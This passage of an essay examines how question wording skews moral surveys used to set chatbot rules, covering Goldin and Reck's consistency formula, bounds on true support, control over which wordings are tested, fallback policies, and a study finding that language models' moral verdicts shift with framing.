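The formula works only if people who give the same answer under every wording tested really prefer that answer. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that this condition fails when people make the same mistake under every wording. The formula also removes only the influence of the wordings someone has tested.

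Finally, the least realistic assumption is that a wording never shifts anyone's answer in the direction opposite to the one it favours. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed some of their answers even when only the layout of the case varied. People who answer at random are as likely to say yes to the unfavourable wording as no to the favourable one, so they add equally to the supposedly consistent yes and no groups.

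For example, suppose 40 in every 100 people always say yes, 20 always say no, 30 give the answer the wording favours and 10 give the opposite answer. Support is 70% under the wording that favours yes and 50% under the wording that favours no, so the formula gives 50/80, or 62.5%. The true figure among consistent people is 40/60, or 67%. Goldin and Reck show that this kind of error always pulls the estimate towards half, so it can understate a lead but can't reverse it.

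### The people whom the formula leaves out

The consistent half of the students may not think like the other half. If they don't, a norm-setter can learn little about the public from their 44%. Goldin and Reck found such a difference in data on workplace pensions, where some employees were enrolled by default and others had to sign up. Employees whose choices followed the default were more likely to want a pension than those whose choices didn't.

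Excluding people who answer moral survey questions inconsistently may mostly exclude people who find the questions difficult. In Peters and Levin's version of the disease problem, wording influenced less numerate people more, so counting only consistent answers would give numerate people more say. It could also make a chatbot stricter without anyone deciding that it should be, because the more consistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' data were also more severe.

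Goldin and Reck mention the philosophical position that none of this matters, because people whose answers follow the wording have no preference worth counting. That is plausible for someone who has never thought about the question, but much less so for someone who has strong reasons on both sides.

If everyone counts, we can infer much less from the data. As long as nobody moves against the wording, true support lies between L and H, which is 58% to 69% for Gallup's pair, if we treat the questions as equivalent, and 22% to 72% for the disease problem. If some people do move against it, the limits become L + H − 1 and L + H, or 0% and 100% where those are tighter. The range is then 27% to 100% for Gallup's pair and 0% to 94% for the disease problem.

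Gallup's lower limit means that most people could oppose a policy that wins under both wordings. In the extreme case, 27% of people always say yes, 42% say yes only to the favourable wording, and 31% say yes only to the unfavourable one. Support is then 69% and 58%. If the 73% who change their answers would all prefer "no" on reflection, only 27% want the policy. So many people are unlikely to say yes only to the unfavourable wording, but inferring majority support from the two results depends on assuming that few do.

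A researcher can narrow the range by comparing consistent and inconsistent people of the same age and education, and assuming that the two groups have similar preferences. Goldin and Reck also suggest randomly varying something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they want, such as time pressure. If some people stop following the wording when they have more time, the researcher can estimate what that group prefers. This might not work for moral cases, because a pause did little to help philosophers.

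Those who write the rules can also show people both wordings before they answer, or have them hear competing descriptions and deliberate. If people correct their inconsistencies about a proposed rule as readily as they did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 2026 experiment, there will be fewer inconsistent answers to argue about.

### Who picks the wordings

All of these methods depend on which wordings someone chooses to test. In the disease problem, averaging one "saved" wording and one "die" wording gives 47% for the certain programme. If a pollster adds another "saved" wording with the same 72% support, the average rises to 55%. If she instead adds another "die" wording with the same support as the first, it falls to 39%. She can produce a majority for or against the certain programme by including more versions of one kind, without writing a biased sentence.

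Duplicate wordings don't affect the rule that an answer must win under every wording, but under that rule anyone who can add one sufficiently slanted wording can block any answer. A slanted wording can also distort the count of consistent respondents. If a new wording reduced support for the certain programme to 5%, while support under the "saved" wording stayed at 72%, estimated support among consistent respondents would fall from 44% to 15%.

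Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to ignore choices that people made when they were confused or manipulated, but want a rigorous justification for each exclusion. A developer with an interest in the result needs such justification even more, because it could call any inconvenient wording manipulative. The developer should decide on its reasons for excluding a wording before it sees the answers, and preferably let somebody else apply them.

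Their paper also contains a useful test of whether two questions differ only in wording. They ask which features of a choice would remain if someone else made it for the person. If a planner chooses a woman's car for her, the car is still red or green, so colour belongs to the options. The time at which she would have chosen no longer applies, so it belongs to the circumstances of her choice. By this test, whether doctors or patients take the final step belongs to the proposal, because it stays the same when a legislator decides. Whether a respondent read about survivors or deaths belongs to the circumstances of her answer.

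A fair procedure might have supporters and opponents of a rule write one version each, require both versions to include the same facts, and give them equal weight. The organisers would publish the versions before the survey and the results for each version afterwards. This works best when there are two recognisable sides. Many questions about chatbots have no organised sides yet, so the participants may be the best source of alternative wordings. In the CoVal study, people wrote their own criteria, but nobody else rated those criteria. Showing them to other participants would have supplied many wordings that OpenAI hadn't written.

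Sample size limits how much these methods can achieve. In CoVal, an average of about 17 people wrote or rated the criteria for each prompt. If they had been split between two wordings of a yes-or-no question, chance could have produced a gap of nearly 50 percentage points. A developer with 1,000 prompts can measure the average effect of a wording change across all of them, but can't check each one. It would do better to choose a few important rules and test those with larger samples.

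### When no answer survives

Sometimes the majority view will still depend on the wording after all this work. The people writing the rules have to make a decision anyway, because a chatbot will respond to the next request in one way or another.

Letting users choose is the easiest solution when the consequences fall mainly on them. If the public is split on whether a chatbot should volunteer moral opinions, each user can turn them on or off. OpenAI's Model Spec already treats tone, level of detail and point of view as defaults that users can change. But users can't choose on behalf of people whom a car might hit or a bomb might kill. OpenAI's hard rules mostly prohibit behaviour that could harm other people.

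Letting users choose also leaves a version of the original problem, because many people never change a setting, and so the default can decide which option the majority ends up with. In a hypothetical example from Goldin and Reck, with figures that reflect earlier research, 40% of a company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.

The norm-setter could then default to the cautious option, meaning the one that would do less harm if wrong or the one that is easier to reverse. This is often good advice, but people can disagree about which option is cautious. In the disease problem, the certain programme avoids the risk that everyone dies, while the gamble avoids accepting 400 deaths. A chatbot that refuses to discuss assisted dying protects some vulnerable people but leaves some dying patients less informed. The norm-setter has to say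 which harm it is trying to prevent and why that harm matters more.

A developer can also decide on other grounds and defend its decision on them. OpenAI did some of this in 2025, when its internal review weighed people's preferences against its safety policy and against risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. It adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. A developer may have good reasons for a rule that no stable majority supports, but it should then defend the rule with those reasons rather than cite the one wording that happened to produce a majority for it.

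When a poll is inconclusive, the right fallback depends on who would be harmed. Letting users choose suits questions of taste and personal values. When other people bear the risk, those who write the rules have to choose between a cautious rule and one they can defend on other grounds.

### Asking language models instead

Testing many wordings on real people is expensive, so a developer could use a language model to simulate the public instead. The developer could give the model a thousand invented personalities and try a hundred versions of a question in an afternoon. However, wording also changes the model's answers, and not necessarily in the way it changes people's.

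In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, but could easily rob a store where he has just finished a job. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement such as "He should rob the store" or its opposite, "He should not rob the store". They answered each version 30 times.

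A model that agrees that he should rob the store ought to disagree that he should not, so its rates of agreement with the two statements should add up to 100%, unless it treats robbing the store as permissible but not required. The table gives the average rates of agreement across all the dilemmas, converted from the published figures.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Total |
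|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models that anyone can download | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models usually rejected both statements. A developer who asked them only whether people "should not" do these things would conclude that the models approved of them. The American models look nearly consistent on average, but in the robbery case they agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" only 2% of the time. Removing randomness from the models' answers didn't make them more consistent, so the inconsistency isn't just noise.

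Some of this probably comes from the response format. The prompt didn't explain what agreeing meant, and the models had to give a verdict before their reasons. When people read a sample of 198 answers in full, they found that 13% gave reasons that contradicted the verdict, and that 38% of the answers the simple count treated as approval weren't approval. On their reading, support for the act was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a much smaller gap than in the small models' raw answers.

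A language model couldn't replace the human readers. Elkins and Chun had a model classify the same answers, and it matched people well on clear support and clear opposition. But it never used the categories for respondents who were unsure or refused to take a side. A developer who used such a model to summarise public comments could miss everyone who said "it depends".

Elkins and Chun studied the models' own verdicts, not their attempts to imitate the public, so the experiment can't show how large the error would be in a simulated poll. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. In one pair of otherwise similar models, the version that reasoned before answering was less than half as sensitive to the framing. But none of the 16 models was fully stable. Unlike a random sample of people, simulated respondents that all come from the same model share its sensitivities,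 so adding more of them won't cancel these out.

A developer could check a model against split ballots that pollsters have already run. If the model reproduces Gallup's two results on assisted dying, including how the gap between them changed from year to year, it may be useful for finding wordings worth testing on people. It would also have to match the results of recent or unpublished polls, because the disease problem and its well-known percentages may be in its training data.
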